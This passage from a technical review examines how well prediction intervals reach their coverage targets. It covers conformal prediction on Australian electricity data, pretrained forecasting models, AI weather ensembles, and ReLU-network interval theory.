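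Careless calibration can reduce coverage far more than dependence does. *pyconformal* (2026) tested the default conformal intervals of a popular forecasting package on electricity data from the Australian state of Victoria, and the 90% intervals covered 64.7% of observations. The default uses two calibration windows. If that leaves two errors for each step ahead, coverage near 2/3 is unsurprising, because even the larger of two exchangeable errors covers a third error with a probability of only 2/3. Plain split conformal prediction, recalibrated for each step ahead on all the errors known so far, reached the 90% target with wider intervals and no adaptive method.

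Adaptive methods sometimes give the infinite intervals that the proof relies on. *conformalForecast* (2026) compared five methods in the five regions of Australia's national electricity market. Coverage ranged from 87.5% to 90.8% for a 90% target. The adaptive method ACP was the most consistent, at about 89.9% in every region, but its average width was infinite in four of the five. Its median widths were ordinary, so only a few intervals were infinite. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), one of six online methods also had an infinite average width on demand in New South Wales. The six had similar coverage, between 92.7% and 95%, but their longest runs of consecutive misses ranged from one to seven half-hours, a difference that would matter to a grid operator.

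Some pretrained models produce prediction intervals without any coverage guarantee. On hourly electricity data with an 80% target, *RareCP* (2026) reports coverage of 81% for TiRex and 80% for Chronos-2. Lag-Llama's intervals were nearly twice as wide but covered only 71%. A user could not have known in advance which model to trust, which is a good reason to calibrate all of them.

### Coverage of AI weather forecasts

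Weather models usually represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same day. The range that holds the middle 90% of the ensemble serves as a 90% interval. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked these ranges for GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM from 2022 to 2024 and found most of them too narrow. They then corrected the ranges with the adaptive method, separately for each grid point.

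With a five-day forecast, it takes five days to learn whether the interval missed. For a version that pads the interval directly in degrees or millimetres, Asch and colleagues prove that a delay of τ steps adds only τ/T to the bound on the deviation. For five-day forecasts made daily over three years, the delay adds about half a percentage point.

After the correction, coverage averaged over the globe was almost exactly 90%, and a standard score that penalises both misses and unnecessarily wide intervals barely changed. The theorem alone does not guarantee coverage this accurate. With a step size of 0.01 and about 1,100 daily GenCast forecasts, the bound by Gibbs and Candès allows coverage at any one place to deviate by 8 percentage points. For AIFS-ENS, with two forecasts a week, it allows 29.

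On days hotter or wetter than 95% of past days for that place and date, the uncorrected ranges contained the actual value less often than usual. The correction helped with heat, though not fully, and made only a marginal difference for heavy rain. Roughly one day in twenty is this extreme, so a 90% interval could miss every such day and still meet its target. The corrections also ignore how neighbouring places vary together, so they don't guarantee coverage for a whole region at once.

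### Intervals from the theory of ReLU networks

Theory about the network itself can also lead to intervals. Wu, who proved a convergence rate for ReLU networks on a single series, trains such a network and simulates many futures. Each simulated step takes the network's forecast, adds a randomly chosen error from the training data and feeds the result back in. The interval runs between two quantiles of the simulated values. A second version also retrains the network on hundreds of simulated series, so the interval reflects uncertainty about the weights.

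Wu proves that, given the actual history so far, the coverage of the first version approaches its target as the series grows. Conformal prediction cannot guarantee coverage given that history. But Wu's theorem doesn't give the coverage for any finite series, and it needs all the assumptions behind Wu's convergence rate and several more. One of these is that the density of the inputs stays above a positive constant wherever they can occur. The normally distributed noise in Wu's simulations violates this condition, although Wu suggests that it may only need to hold near the current inputs. For the second version, Wu assumes without proof that the network's estimation error converges to a limiting distribution.

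The target coverage in the tests appears to be 95%. On simulated series with ten inputs, the second version covered 86.6% of next values after training on 200 points and 95.5% after 500. It did worse on real data, and the table gives its average coverage on seven yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition.

| Past values used as inputs | Trained on 50 values | Trained on 100 values |
|---|---|---|
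| 1 | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 62.4% |

Coverage fell when the network had more data, the opposite of what one would expect from an asymptotic theorem. Overfitting is the likely cause, because Wu measures the errors on the training data, where they are too small.

Split conformal prediction avoids this by using held-out errors, but it leaves less data for training. With 100 values, the planner could train on 80 and use the largest error on the other 20 as the margin. The interval would then cover a new value with probability 20/21, or about 95%, if the errors were exchangeable. Wu compares the network only with kernel regression, an older smoothing method, so it remains unclear how the two kinds of interval would compare on the same series.
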